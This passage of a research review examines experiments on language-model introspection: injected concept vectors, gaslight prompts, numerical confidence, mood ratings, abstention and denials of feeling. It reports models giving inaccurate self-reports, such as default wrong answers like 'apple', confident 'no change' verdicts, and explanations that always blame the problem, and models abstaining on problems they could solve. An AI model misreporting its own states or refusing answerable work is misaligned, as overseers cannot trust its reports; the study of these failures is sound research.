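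Qwen named the wrong concept 4,733 times, and 3,542 of those answers (75%) were "apple". "Apple" was also Llama's most common wrong answer, at 21%. Qwen's other wrong answers, too, were on average more concrete and pleasant than the injected concepts. Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the models detect a change without identifying it, and then give a default word. They compare this to Nisbett and Wilson's view that people invent explanations for their own behaviour.

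Part of their argument is that the wrong names were unrelated to the injected concepts. But the automatic marker had instructions to accept any related word, such as "cold" for "snow", and to mark a name wrong only if it was clearly unrelated, so the wrong names were bound to look unrelated. The concentration of wrong names on one word is better evidence, although the researchers can't fully explain it. Qwen gives "apple" a 97% probability when asked to "Name a word", but Llama gives it only 0.01%.

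An outside reader could make good use of this habit. "Apple" was not among the 821 concepts, so discarding every report of an apple would remove three-quarters of Qwen's wrong names and almost no correct ones. (In an experiment that did inject apples, the same rule would discard correct reports.)

Lederman and Mahowald did not measure the models' confidence in the names, so it is unknown whether the models were less certain of the wrong ones. They did measure how early each name appeared in Qwen's replies. Wrong names came after about 12 words. Correct names came after about 15 words when the injection was at layer 20, and after about 43 when it was at layer 35. An early name is therefore more suspect than a late one, but a model could say "apple" early and still sound completely sure of it.

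### Separating detection from naming

To test whether detection and naming depend on different mechanisms, Lederman and Mahowald replaced the model's "Ok." at the start of the conversation with the name of the concept, such as "Bread." This raised Qwen's detection rate by at most 11 percentage points, but raised correct naming by up to 18, from 6.1% to 23.8% at layer 35. Showing a model the answer would help it name the concept whatever mechanism it normally used, which weakens the result as evidence for separate mechanisms.

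In another test, they stopped the injection at the end of the prompt instead of continuing it while Qwen replied. Qwen detected the injection about as often, but mentioned the concept much less often when the injection was at layer 50 or later. At those layers, the vector seems to make Qwen name the concept by making the word more likely as Qwen writes. Between layers 20 and 40, where Qwen detected the most injections, stopping early made no clear difference to how often it mentioned the concept.

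In the list test by Pearson-Vogel and colleagues, where the injection had already stopped, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B chose "programming" on 99.7% of the trials where that concept had been injected, and "truth" on 95.6% of the trials where truth had been. It showed little or no ability to identify cats, bread or death. But it chose "programming" on about 43% of all trials, so if the nine concepts were equally common, that answer would be right only about a quarter of the time. Its choice of "love" was more reliable, because it seldom chose "love" unless the researchers had injected that concept.

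Naming also varies between models. *Did I See It or Think It?* (Khezresmaeilzadeh, Azizi and colleagues, 2026) tested six models that accept images as well as text. Each model had to say what it saw, whether the researchers had injected a thought, and what the thought was. The researchers also asked for the first word that came to mind, to measure how often a vector produces its own name without any question about thoughts.

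| Model | Injections detected | Concept named exactly when asked about thoughts | Concept named when asked for any word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 44.7% | 31.3% | 3.3% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 61.3% | 3.3% | 8.7% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | 28.0% | 6.0% | 10.7% |

Lederman and Mahowald's account fits the two Qwen models well. These models reported many injections but named the injected concept less often than when they were simply asked for a word. Gemma named the concept almost ten times as often when asked about thoughts as when asked for a word, so its answers seem to depend on more than a general tendency to say the concept's name. However, the comparison uses only one wording of the request for a word, and the "apple" case shows that such wording can matter a great deal.

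### Whether the text merely looks unusual

A model might also report an injection because it inferred from the text alone that something was wrong. Injecting "bread" makes the model expect text about bread, so an ordinary prompt that never mentions bread may seem improbable. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* calls this explanation "probability matching".

Lederman and Mahowald tested whether a model reports an injection only because the text looks odd. They showed the model a transcript of the experiment with a different model and asked whether that other model had received an injection. If the model were relying only on odd text, it should suspect the other model as readily as itself. At many layers it did, but at some early layers it reported injections in itself much more often. A previous version of the paper took this difference as evidence that the model had direct access to its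 own state.

The researchers have since lost confidence in that reading. When they asked the model about itself in the same long transcript format, it reported few injections at those layers, so the prompt's length may explain the original difference. When they asked it a shorter question about another model, it made many more false accusations, though often still fewer than its reports about itself.

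The "Bread." test counts somewhat against the explanation. If a prompt without bread looked odd to a model steered towards bread, adding the word should have made the prompt look more normal and lowered detection. Instead, detection rose slightly at most layers. But some of the reports clearly come from a tendency to accept strange claims. With a strong injection at layer 30, Qwen answered 29% of the time that it could feel that it had hands.

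### Altered activations or a strange prompt

Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel ask what models detect when they detect something. They set two conditions for introspection. One is privileged access, which injection experiments satisfy by design. The other is second-order computation, which means that the report must come from a representation of the model's own state. They compare a model that meets this condition to a computer program that can obtain a description of the values in its memory as well as use them. A language model uses its activations in every task, including labelling a film review as positive, which nobody would call introspection.

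Accuracy in Lindsey's design can't establish the second condition, because "my activations were altered" and "my state is unusual" are both true on every trial with an injection and both false on every sham trial. Singh and colleagues therefore added a third type of trial, called "gaslight", in which they left the activations alone but began the prompt with a series of sentences such as "You are obsessed with X."

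Of the five open models tested, Qwen2.5-72B almost never reported an injection. The other four (Llama 3.1 70B and 8B, Qwen3-32B and Gemma 3 27B) often reported one on gaslight trials. For three of the five models, the table gives the share of trials they called injections when the only other option was that nothing had happened.

| Model | Sham trials | Injection trials | Gaslight trials |
|---|---|---|---|
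| Gemma 3 27B | 0% | 10.9% | 48.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 19.6% | 35.8% | 32.9% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0% | 0% | 3.8% |

Gemma reported an injection more than four times as often after a strange prompt as after an actual injection. But a model that has just read that it is obsessed with garlic might reasonably choose "injection" when the only other option is "nothing". Gemma was even asked which concept the researcher had "made you think about".

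A version with a third option, manipulation through the prompt, removes this ambiguity. With one wording, Llama 3.1 70B answered "injection" on 40% of injection trials and "prompt manipulation" on 38%. On gaslight trials, it answered "injection" 17% of the time and "prompt manipulation" 28%. Among only the trials where it reported some interference, it answered "injection" on 52% of injection trials and 38% of gaslight trials. Its answers therefore contained only a little information about the source of the disturbance.

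Singh and colleagues conclude that the models' reports are consistent with a general sensitivity to anything irregular. This seems right as far as it goes, but on gaslight trials, where the manipulation is visible in the text, Llama still answered that nothing had happened 55% of the time. A model that can't recognise a manipulation it has just read may have trouble with the question, whether or not it also has trouble observing its activations.

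Images can cause the same mistake. With one wording of the prompt, Gemma reported an injected thought for 93% of ordinary pictures when nothing had been injected. It named things it associated with the picture, such as "temptation" for an apple. With the main prompt, it made only three false reports in 972 trials.

Gemma also made the opposite mistake. When Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues injected the visual concept of an object at the positions where the model processes the image, Gemma reported seeing the object on nearly half the trials but almost never reported an injection. Stronger random vectors at the same positions led it to report an injection on up to 46% of trials. When asked to caption real photographs, Gemma mentioned an injected object that was absent from the photograph in 87% of its captions.

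### What would count as better evidence

Passing the test with three options would not be enough for Singh and colleagues, who accept that a simple detector could learn to tell the two kinds of manipulation apart. They would find a signal more convincing if it responded to many kinds of abnormal processing and if the model used it, for instance to hedge its answers. The signal should also be separable from the cue that triggers it. For example, if a model seems to detect injections by the size of its activations, researchers should test it with large activations and no injection, and with injections that leave the size unchanged.

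They cite the work on Gemma's detection circuit in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* as first steps in this direction. That work doesn't settle whether the circuit represents an alteration or just an irregularity. A natural next experiment would test whether gaslight prompts suppress the same features.

Lindsey provides some evidence that Claude models can distinguish an injected concept from the text they are reading. When Lindsey injected an unrelated concept while a model read a sentence, the model could often name the concept and repeat the sentence word for word. This means the model did not simply mistake the concept for something it had read, although the task did not require it to say how the concept got there.

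### Less certain answers to any question

*Introspection or entropy?*, a forum post by Agastya Sridharan, offers a simpler explanation of why injected models say "yes". Sridharan injected 50 concepts into 14 open models and measured the gap between the scores for "yes" and "no" just before the answer:

L = score for "yes" − score for "no"

P(yes) = 1 / (1 + e^(−L)), if these are the only two answers

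A negative gap means that the model favours "no". Sridharan found that injection tends to shrink the gap towards zero, whatever the question, and that the answer moved more when the model was initially surer. Injection pushed confident denials towards "yes", and it often pushed confident "yes" answers towards "no", for instance when the question was whether the Earth is round.

Averaged across the models, injection shifted answers to the question about injected thoughts towards "yes" about as much as it shifted answers to factual questions, such as whether the Earth is flat. The difference was 0.013 (95% interval −0.138 to 0.163). But the difference varied widely between models, from +4.14 in one small Qwen model to −2.83 in a larger one, so the average doesn't show that injection affects the two kinds of question equally in any particular model.

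Lindsey tested unrelated questions and found no rise in "yes" answers, but Sridharan objects that counting answers can miss a real shift. If injection raises L by 4 on a question where it starts at −10, the probability of "yes" goes from 0.005% to 0.25%, which is too small a change to show up in the count. The same rise from −2 would increase the probability from 12% to 88%.

Lederman and Mahowald measured probabilities as well as answers, so their data partly address this objection. Using the logit lens, they found that injection left the odds of "yes" on factual questions at or below normal through most layers of both models. But on trials where the models denied an injection, the odds of "yes" in the middle layers were often 10 to 1,000 times higher than on sham trials.

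Shrinking L cannot by itself make "yes" more likely than "no", because multiplying a negative L by a factor between 0 and 1 leaves it negative. It could produce some reports of injected thoughts, but the 90% detection rates that Gemma reached for some concepts require some other effect as well.

In a further test, Sridharan asked about one concept while injecting either that concept or a very different one. No model moved significantly further towards "yes" when the concepts matched, which supports Lederman and Mahowald's view that detection doesn't depend on content. When a model names the concept correctly, Sridharan attributes this to the vector, which is still active while the model writes. A member of Pearson-Vogel's team replied that their experiment switched the vector off before the model answered, and that leaving it on adds noise to the scores. This is a good reply, but only for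 the concepts their model could identify.

If Sridharan is right, lower confidence in "no" would still be useful to someone looking for unreliable reports, because it would be a sign that something had disturbed the model. But it wouldn't show what the disturbance was, and it would appear just as readily when the question was about the shape of the Earth.

### Three confidences for one report

Suppose Gemma 3 27B says, "You injected a thought about garlic." The published rates for this model allow a rough estimate of how much confidence each part of the report deserves. Let b be the share of trials with an injection, g the share with a gaslight prompt and s the share with neither. From Singh and colleagues, Gemma reports an injection on 10.9% of injection trials and 48.5% of gaslight trials. From Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues, it does so on 0.3% of trials with neither, and names the concept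 exactly in about 70% of its correct detections (31.3 / 44.7). Then

P(report) = 0.109b + 0.485g + 0.003s

P(something unusual | report) = (0.109b + 0.485g) / P(report)

P(activations altered | report) = 0.109b / P(report)

P(garlic injected | report) = 0.70 × P(activations altered | report)

| Setting | Something is unusual | The activations were altered | The injected concept was garlic |
|---|---|---|---|
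| Half injections, half sham trials | 97% | 97% | 68% |
| One third each of injections, gaslight prompts and sham trials | 99% | 18% | 13% |
| One injection in 1,000, one gaslight prompt in 10, otherwise neither | 95% | 0.2% | 0.1% |

The two studies used different prompts, layers and strengths, so the figures are only illustrative. The figures also don't distinguish between concepts, although Gemma responds differently to different ones.

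In all three settings, the evidence would justify high confidence that something is unusual, but it would justify high confidence that someone altered the activations only when strange prompts are absent and injections are common. Checking the prompt helps, but if injections are as rare as one in 1,000, the chance that the activations were altered rises only to about 4%.

Confidence that the injected word was "garlic" can never exceed confidence that there was an injection, and how much lower it should be depends on the model and the word. For Gemma, the 70% may be reasonable. If Qwen3-235B named "apple" in Lederman and Mahowald's experiment, confidence in that word should be close to zero, even though the report that something had happened was probably true.

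## Numerical confidence that varies when the verbal answer does not

In the injection experiments described so far, researchers asked models whether something had changed but not how sure they were. Ferrara (2026) asked for both using Open-Weight Masked Introspection (*OWMI*), the testing framework mentioned earlier for its two extra comparisons. It is one of the few frameworks that score confidence in introspective reports directly.

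### How the test works

Each trial starts with an item from an ordinary benchmark, such as a school arithmetic problem. While the model reads the item, the software either alters its activations, usually at layer 16, or leaves them alone on a sham trial. In the main tests, before answering the item, the model has to report whether its computation changed. It replies in a fixed format that includes a verdict and a confidence between 0 and 1. Each item appears in both kinds of trial, so every altered trial has a matching sham.

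Ferrara rescaled, blanked out or replaced activations instead of injecting concepts as Lindsey did, so there was no concept for the model to name. The change stayed active while the model read the question about it in half the trials, and stopped before the question in the other half. An active change could distort how the model reads the question, which would affect the reply even if the model hadn't detected the change.

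The random-change control tests whether a model detects the particular change or just any damage. Researchers usually give the random vector the same size as the real change. Ferrara argues that this makes the control too weak, because a random vector mostly misses the directions the model uses and so disrupts it less. The study instead tried to match the two changes by their effect on next-word probabilities. This worked for Qwen2.5-7B, where the average shifts were 0.231 and 0.234. For Mistral-7B, the random vector disrupted the output about 40% more than the real change. For the other six models, the random vector matched the real change only in size.

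The outside observer is an unaltered copy of the model that sees only the visible text and answers the same question in the third person. In the main tests, the question comes before the altered model has written anything, so the observer sees only the benchmark item. Its answers can show whether some items make a model more likely to report a change, but not whether damaged output reveals the change.

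### Reports at chance

Ferrara tested eight open models with 0.5 to 15 billion weights. The largest test used 11,216 pairs of change and sham trials on Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B. The models' reports separated the two kinds of trial with an AUROC of 0.5007, which is effectively chance. A smaller test of all eight models had 508 usable pairs and gave a d′ of zero. A third test altered other components and layers in three models and gave an AUROC of 0.504. When asked which layer had changed, these models mostly declined to name one.

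The activations did contain information about whether a trial was a change or a sham. Linear probes at layer 16 distinguished the two with 95.8% accuracy in Qwen and 75.0% in Mistral. At layers 20 and 24, the probes made no errors on the 48 examples held back for testing.

Ferrara also trained a copy of Qwen2.5-7B to report changes, using 400 examples with a change and 400 without. The trained copy then correctly classified all 100 new changes and all 100 sham trials, although its true error rates could be as high as about 3%. The question and reply format therefore do not prevent a model from reporting a change correctly.

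This comparison is indirect because the two tests changed activations in different ways. The trained model learned to report when the software had replaced its activations at the first three positions in the text with a random vector. In the large test of Qwen and Mistral, the software rescaled existing activations by various amounts. The trained model might have missed some of those changes too.

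The large test's size also offers limited reassurance, because adding trials doesn't make a test more sensitive when a model nearly always gives the same answer. Qwen almost always answered "no change". In the eight-model test, Mistral claimed a change on 94.9% of change trials and 89.5% of sham trials. A model that always gives the same answer has an AUROC of 0.5 whatever information its activations contain, and thousands more trials only make that estimate more precise. As with Gemma's default "no", such a model's activations might contain some evidence of a change, but too little to alter its answer.

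Unreadable replies were more common after a change, which further complicates the result. Ferrara normally left out any pair with an unreadable reply. Counting such replies as no evidence of a change instead moves d′ in the large test from 0.004 to −0.122. That shift is much larger than the original estimate, but neither value suggests that the models detected the changes.

The answers of one model, GLM-4-9B, did respond to some changes. It reported a change on 6.7% of trials with the intended change, 4.5% of sham trials and 38% of trials with a random change. At these rates, its answers would separate random changes from shams with an AUROC of about 0.67. Seven of the eight models reported random changes more often than intended ones. Ferrara takes this as a sign that the models react to disturbance in general and have no access to what specifically was altered.

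That explanation seems reasonable, but the question was whether anything had changed, and after a random change the correct answer is "yes". The finding that reports are at chance therefore applies to the intended changes, and at least one model appears to do better with others. The software had not matched GLM's random changes for their effect on the model's output, so they may simply have been more disruptive.

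### Confidence in an answer that never changes

In the eight-model test, Qwen2.5-7B gave 190 readable reports and answered "no change" in every one. Its confidence was lower when the answer was wrong.

| Trials | Readable reports | Share correct | Mean confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| With a change | 94 | 0% | 0.620 |
| Sham | 96 | 100% | 0.858 |
| All | 190 | 50.5% | 0.740 |

The last row is arithmetic from the other two:

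mean confidence = (94 × 0.620 + 96 × 0.858) / 190 = 0.740

Qwen was therefore overconfident by about 24 percentage points. Its expected calibration error must be at least that large, because the average size of the gap across groups of reports cannot be smaller than the overall gap. But the same ratings would be too low if changes were rare.

The confidence ratings separated accurate from inaccurate reports with an AUROC of 0.647, which would modestly help someone deciding which reports to discard. If the ratings for accurate and inaccurate reports followed bell curves of equal width, keeping the more confident half of the reports would raise accuracy from 51% to about 60%.

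Ferrara treats the verdict and the confidence as two channels of the same self-report, and rejects the description of Qwen as a model that cannot detect a change but knows when it has missed one. Because Qwen always answers "no change", its confidence in that answer works as a finer-grained answer to the original question. A developer could treat every "no change" below some confidence threshold as a "yes", which would give a weak detector of changes.

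This also explains how the result can fit Fleming and Lau's point that someone who is guessing cannot tell their right answers from their wrong ones. Qwen's verdicts are no better than guesses, but its confidence shows that it has some evidence about the change, even though the verdicts don't reflect that evidence.

GLM-4-9B had the next highest AUROC, at 0.587 over 178 reports. Unlike Qwen, it occasionally reported a change, so separating correct from wrong reports was not quite the same as separating sham from change trials. For separating sham from change trials, its confidence had an AUROC of 0.571, and the lower bound of the 95% interval was 0.503. Confidence did not predict correctness better than chance in any of the other six models.

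### How strong the evidence is

Qwen and GLM stand out partly because they had the two largest values among eight, and Ferrara did not correct for choosing them afterwards. A rough correction is possible from the published intervals. Qwen's interval runs from 0.577 to 0.719, which implies a standard error of about 0.036:

z = (0.647 − 0.5) / 0.036 ≈ 4.1

If confidence were uninformative, a value as far from chance as Qwen's would occur about once in 20,000 tests. Multiplying that probability by eight, to account for the eight models, still gives less than 0.001. The same calculation for GLM gives about 0.07, above the usual threshold of 0.05. If the intervals are right, this supports Ferrara's view that Qwen's result is established and GLM's is only suggestive.

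The intervals for numerical confidence are probably too narrow. The 96 sham trials for each model came from only 24 benchmark items, each used four times. Ferrara had the models always choose the most probable next word, so the four sham trials for an item should give practically the same reply. The intervals for numerical confidence assume these replies are independent, although the intervals for detection account for repeated items. If each item effectively counted only once, Qwen's interval would be about twice as wide, roughly 0.50 to 0.79, and the result would no longer be statistically significant after correcting for tests on eight models. The change trials may have varied more between repeats, so the correct interval is probably wider than the reported one but narrower than this estimate.

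More data from the same model should settle this. The large test included 7,570 usable pairs from Qwen and 32 items from each benchmark instead of two, but Ferrara reports the confidence comparison only for the eight-model test. In a pilot with 24 pairs, Qwen's confidence had no apparent relation to whether there was a change. The pilot was so small that it is only weak evidence against the later result, but it is another reason to make the comparison with the large test's data.

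Even if the effect is real, the disturbance might lower Qwen's confidence in any answer, as Sridharan found in *Introspection or entropy?* with injected concepts. The fall in confidence would then not specifically reflect a judgement about its own state.

One useful control would be Qwen's confidence after a random change. The software had matched these changes closely to the intended ones for this model, but Ferrara reports confidence only for trials with intended changes and shams. If confidence fell equally after random and intended changes, the drop would be a sign of disturbance in general. If it fell only after intended changes, the drop would depend on what the software had altered.

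The other control is to apply the same change while asking the model an unrelated question, such as whether Paris is in France, and to have it rate its confidence in the answer. If that confidence fell just as much, the effect would not be specific to introspective reports.

The published figures also combine trials where the change was still active during the question with trials where it had stopped. If confidence fell only in the first group, the change might have directly affected how the model read the question or wrote its rating. A fall in the second group would have to come from effects of the change that lasted until the model gave its rating.

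The averages also don't show how confidence fell. Qwen might have been somewhat less sure on many change trials, or it might have written a figure near zero on a few. The second pattern would be ambiguous, because a model that answers "no change" with a confidence of 0 may mean that it has zero confidence that there was a change. A histogram of the ratings would show which pattern occurred.

### Asking for a number can shift the reading

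Researchers also ask models to rate states other than confidence. In *Don't Ask*, Martorell and Bianchi (2026) compared a model's numerical ratings of its own wellbeing, interest, focus and impulsivity with linear probes for the same four states. An earlier version was titled *Quantitative introspection in language models*. In the current version, they question what the ratings measure and warn against relying on them.

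They used eight open models, with 1 to 27 billion weights, in 100 conversations each. After every exchange, they made a copy of the conversation and asked the model, for instance, to rate from 0 to 9 how happy it was right now. They then discarded the copy, so the question could not influence the rest of the conversation. Models often settle on the same few digits, so the researchers calculated an average from the probabilities of all ten:

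rating = Σᵢ i × P(i), for i from 0 to 9

In one example, Llama 3.1 8B answered 5, but its rating by this formula was 5.29.

For the wellbeing probe, the researchers had each model answer neutral questions under instructions to be happy or to be sad, then found the direction that best separated its activations under the two instructions. They built the other probes the same way. These probes may measure the mood a model is expressing instead of a lasting internal state, and the researchers take no position on whether the models feel anything.

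The researchers took a reading from each probe while the model wrote its previous response and another at the start of its numerical answer. To measure how much the question had shifted the reading, they compared the second reading with one taken at the start of the model's next reply in the original conversation, where the question was not asked.

| State | Link between rating and probe before the question | Link between rating and probe after the question | Shift after asking about the state | Shift after asking about response length |
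|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wellbeing | 0.11 | 0.33 | −2.81 | −2.85 |
| Interest | 0.02 | 0.27 | −5.27 | −5.23 |
| Focus | 0.03 | 0.09 | −1.10 | −1.44 |
| Impulsivity | 0.03 | 0.09 | +2.96 | +2.74 |

Each link is the number of standard deviations the rating changes when the probe changes by one, so 0 means no relation. The shifts are also in standard deviations. Across all models and states, the probes explained 1.0% of the variation in ratings before the question and 8.4% after it. Over a ten-turn conversation, the average happiness rating rose by 0.7 points while the wellbeing probe's reading fell.

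The ratings do depend on the model's activations. When Martorell and Bianchi steered the models along a probe's direction, the rating moved the expected way in 25 of the 32 combinations of model and state. But in Llama 3.2 3B, steering that stopped before the question greatly changed the probe readings but barely changed any rating except the one for focus. Steering from the question onwards had 68 to 104% of the effect of steering throughout.

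It is less clear that the question changes the model's state. The model is about to write a digit after the question, but a sentence in the comparison. That difference alone could shift the readings of a probe trained on ordinary prose, which would explain why a question about the length of the last response had nearly the same effect as one about happiness. Martorell and Bianchi acknowledge that the later reading may partly reflect the rating the model is about to give, which would also inflate the link between the two. The ratings would still look unreliable, because they are almost unrelated to the probe readings from before the question. Asking how the model had felt while writing its last response only slightly strengthened the link to those earlier readings.

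The ratings were not specific to the state in the question either. In six of the seven Llama and Gemma models, a rating was, on average, more strongly linked to another state's probe than to its own. A model's rating of itself also predicted its rating of the user almost as well as it predicted its rating of "the assistant". Larger models distinguished themselves from the user more clearly, but their ratings did not follow the matching probe any more closely.

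These results do not explain why Qwen was less confident after a change in Ferrara's test, because the model received the same question on change and sham trials. The question could still have made the difference between those trials harder to detect. It typically reduced the spread of probe readings to about a fifth of its usual size, so states that had been far apart became much more alike. If the same happens with altered activations, a difference that was clearer before the question might not show up in either the model's report or its confidence.

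Confidence may also behave differently from ratings of mood. Martorell and Bianchi cite evidence that a model forms its confidence in an answer while writing it and retains that confidence until asked. They also cite a study in which asking a model for its confidence barely changed the probabilities of its answers to multiple-choice questions. Both findings concern answers about the world, and nobody has yet shown that they apply to confidence in introspective reports.

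The mood ratings could help test this, because the probabilities behind each rating are a possible measure of confidence in the report. A rating of 5 can come from a model that puts nearly all its probability on 5, or from one that splits it between 1 and 9. If the first kind of rating agreed better with the probe reading taken before the question, a narrow spread would suggest a more reliable report.

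## Declining to answer, and standing disclaimers about inner states

A confidence figure lets a model answer while marking the answer as doubtful. Whether it should decline instead depends on its access to the state in question. For example, "I can't tell which layer changed" is a good reply unless the model could have named the layer.

### What a test of abstention needs

A fair test includes questions about states the model can access and questions about states it can't. In the invented example below, each model gets 50 questions of each kind. When a model reports a state, it is right 90% of the time if the state is accessible and 10% of the time if it isn't.

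| Model | Accessible: reports | Accessible: abstains | Inaccessible: reports | Inaccessible: abstains | Right choices | Correct reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always abstains | 0 | 50 | 0 | 50 | 50 | none given |
| Never abstains | 50 | 0 | 50 | 0 | 50 | 50 of 100 |
| Abstains at random on 60% | 20 | 30 | 20 | 30 | 50 | 20 of 40 |
| Abstains selectively | 40 | 10 | 10 | 40 | 80 | 37 of 50 |

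A model chooses correctly when it reports on a state it can access or abstains on one it can't. The model that never abstains gives 45 correct reports about accessible states and 45 false ones about inaccessible states, and a reader can't tell which are which. Always abstaining avoids the false reports but also withholds the correct ones. Abstaining at random reduces the number of reports without making them more reliable.

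The number of right choices also depends on the mix of questions. If 90 of the 100 questions were about inaccessible states, the model that always abstains would score 90. The difference between the two abstention rates avoids this problem:

selectivity = P(abstain | inaccessible) − P(abstain | accessible)

This is 0 for the first three models and 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 for the last, whatever the mix.

The hard part is deciding which states the model can access. The test shouldn't rely on the model's willingness to report them, or on a probe, which may find information that the model can't use. A more direct method is to remove the option to abstain and see whether the model's answers beat chance.

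### Declining to name a layer

The closest direct data on introspective reports come from Ferrara's masked-introspection tests. In one test, Qwen2.5-7B, Gemma 2 9B and Mistral 7B also had to name the layer that had changed. In 967 of the 1,184 trials with a change, the models said they could not name the layer. They gave a number in 88 trials and an unusable reply in the other 129, so they declined in 92% of usable replies.

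Declining was probably the right response, since these models could not tell whether anything had changed. But the figures cover only questions about a state the models could not access, with no accessible case for comparison, so the models may have recognised a limit or just given a stock reply to an odd question. Ferrara treats the refusals as evidence only of how the models respond to the question, and draws no conclusion about whether they can locate a change. Some of the refusals may not be abstentions, because a model that wrongly concludes nothing changed has no layer to name.

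The 88 numerical answers could help if they were right more often than forced guesses on the remaining trials, but Ferrara did not score them.

In an experiment described earlier, Zou and colleagues found that three open models could often say at which of ten labelled words the researchers had injected a concept, which suggests that the models have some access to this information. Researchers could ask these models for both the word and the layer of the same injection, and allow "I can't tell" as an answer to each. A model that abstains selectively would name the word and decline to name the layer.

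### When the option to abstain causes abstention

Offering a model the chance to abstain can affect how often it does so. In *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty*, Ling, Liu and colleagues (2025) asked models to judge, in logic problems, whether a conclusion was true or false given some premises, then added a third option, "Unknown". Every problem had a definite answer, but the models chose "Unknown" on 34.5% of them, and their accuracy fell by 19.8 points. Adding the same option to ordinary four-option questions made little difference.

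The current version of the study tests three lightweight models: DeepSeek-V4-Flash, OpenAI's GPT-5.4-nano and Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. It includes no flagship models and none of the models that OpenAI and Google have released since.

The wording of the extra option hardly affected how often the models chose it. They chose "I don't know", which describes the respondent, and "Indeterminate", which describes the problem, about as often as "Unknown". Even the unrelated words "Triangular" and "Cerulean" changed the abstention rate by at most 6.2 points. One model wrote that it would go with "Cerulean" as "a placeholder for uncertainty".

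When the researchers removed the option and reran the problems on which the models had abstained, the models got 66.1% right, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. If a model either knows the answer or guesses, the share it knows, k, follows from

0.661 = k + ½ × (1 − k), so k = 0.32

The models could therefore solve about a third of the problems they had declined. Ling and colleagues argue that models learn to imitate the surface pattern of abstention instead of expressing real uncertainty. Their figures support a milder conclusion. Without the extra option, the models solved 79.4% of all the problems, which gives roughly these numbers for every 1,000 problems:

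| | Right without the option | Wrong without the option |
|---|---|---|
| Chose "Unknown" when offered | 228 | 117 |
| Answered | 566 | 89 |
| Abstention rate | 29% | 57% |

The models abstained about twice as often on problems they would have got wrong, so their abstentions gave some information about their ability. They also chose "Unknown" on 85.1% of a separate set of problems whose premises did leave the answer open.

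GPT-5.4-nano's abstentions on one problem set were the best justified in Ling and colleagues' study. It abstained on 69.4% of the problems, and its accuracy on those problems without the option to abstain was only 52.5%, which is indistinguishable from guessing. Ling and colleagues nevertheless single out this result as the clearest case against genuine uncertainty because the model abstained so often.

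The models did not need to examine themselves to decide when to abstain. They abstained more often on problems that took more steps to solve, and anyone can tell that a long problem is likely to be hard.

The researchers also asked the models for an introspective report on why they had abstained. The models could attribute an abstention either to their own inability or to the problem being objectively unanswerable. They said the problem was unanswerable in 94.6 to 100% of cases, depending on the model and problem set. Every problem had an answer, so this explanation was always wrong.

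What Ling and colleagues call an introspective gap may be an ordinary error in logic. "Unknown" is a legitimate answer to this type of problem, meaning that the premises don't settle the question. A model that wrongly reached that conclusion would be describing its reasoning accurately when it attributed its abstention to the problem. But the explanation is almost always the same, so it doesn't help a reader find the unnecessary abstentions.

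Post-training seems to be part of why models abstain. In the two smallest models of Google's Gemma 4 family, the versions trained to follow instructions abstained much more than the base versions, which lack that training. The gap nearly disappeared in the two largest models, partly because their base versions abstained more than the smaller ones did.

Introspection experiments would benefit from asking each question both with and without "I can't tell" as an answer option. The forced answers would show how many abstentions were unnecessary.

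### Denials of feeling in 115 models

Forcing a model to answer doesn't help with questions about its feelings in ordinary use, because nobody knows the correct answer. Researchers can still measure how often models deny having feelings, as DeTure (2026) did for 115 models in *Consciousness with the Serial Numbers Filed Off*, using about 40 conversations per model.

In each conversation, the model first proposed a creative writing prompt that it would choose "purely for your own enjoyment", then wrote the piece, and finally described the texture of its thinking and rated it on 16 scales, such as "simulated" to "authentic". Another language model labelled the denials and hedges, and people checked a random sample of the labels.

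Models denied having preferences in 11.4% of conversations at the first stage, and denied having experiences in 18.0% at the last. In 84 of the 115 models, the denial rate was no higher than 25% at either stage. Among the other 31, OpenAI's GPT-5.1 went from 5% at the first stage to 85% at the last, while models in the Qwen 3.5 family had rates of 82 to 95% at both.

DeTure describes the denials as trained, but a survey of finished models can't establish their cause. That would require comparing versions from before and after post-training, the kind of comparison that showed how Gemma and OLMo acquired their default "no" to questions about injected thoughts. The survey's first question also presupposes that the model enjoys things, and its last stage begins by citing research on introspection, so a model that accepts whatever a user presupposes would deny very little.

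DeTure treats choosing a writing prompt as a sign of a preference, and a later denial as incoherent. Yet any model that follows the instruction must choose something, whether or not it has a preference. GPT-5.1 could also, without contradicting itself, suggest a story and then deny that writing it felt like anything.

A more basic problem is that the scoring rewards a model for never abstaining, although nobody knows whether the states in question are accessible or even exist. Each model gets a score out of 100, with deductions for denials and half-deductions for hedges, so a model that claimed a rich inner life in every conversation would score 100. DeTure, an independent researcher, also credits Claude as a co-author, and Claude models are among those ranked.

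The survey does provide good evidence that denials vary with the model and the question, but it can't tell us which denials are mistaken.

### Injected pain

Planting a state in the model gives researchers something to check its reports against. In *All Quiet on the Neural Front*, Ferrara used a pain vector that other researchers had made by contrasting descriptions of pain with matched descriptions of fear, sadness and painless bodily sensations. Ferrara tested Llama 3.1 8B and the Qwen2.5 models with 7 billion and 32 billion weights. He also tested each Qwen model with the denial-removing add-on mentioned earlier.

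Ferrara injected the vector at four strengths while a model read a neutral task and wrote its answer. The model then had to choose between pain, sadness, fear, a push with no emotional character, and nothing. Ferrara worded the question in three ways, telling the model that researchers might have altered its activations, asking about an injected pattern, or asking "how do you feel right now?"

To control for clues in the altered answers, Ferrara repeated each question with the same text but no vector. The smaller models named pain in only one of 36 combinations of model, wording and strength. In that combination, Llama named it in 4 of 120 trials with the vector and 3 of 120 with the text alone. The larger Qwen never named pain in 2,880 trials, with or without the add-on.

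In a second protocol, the vector stayed on while the model read and answered the question. At about the strength that had changed models' behavior in the original research, the models named pain in at most 1.9% of reports. At the highest strength, Llama named it in 37.8% of reports, but with the same steering it also answered "pain" 38.3% of the time when Ferrara asked about the tone of a neutral passage by someone else. The vector apparently made Llama more likely to find pain in whatever it was asked about, so the 37.8% is not good evidence of introspection.

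Pain reports clearly exceeded this control in only one case. At the highest strength, the smaller Qwen with the add-on named pain in 2.2% of reports about itself (about 8 of 360) and never when judging the passage (95% interval for the difference 0.8 to 3.9 points). Most replies at this strength contained no usable choice, so another model had to classify them. Since Ferrara made ten such comparisons, this is weak evidence that the model could report pain.

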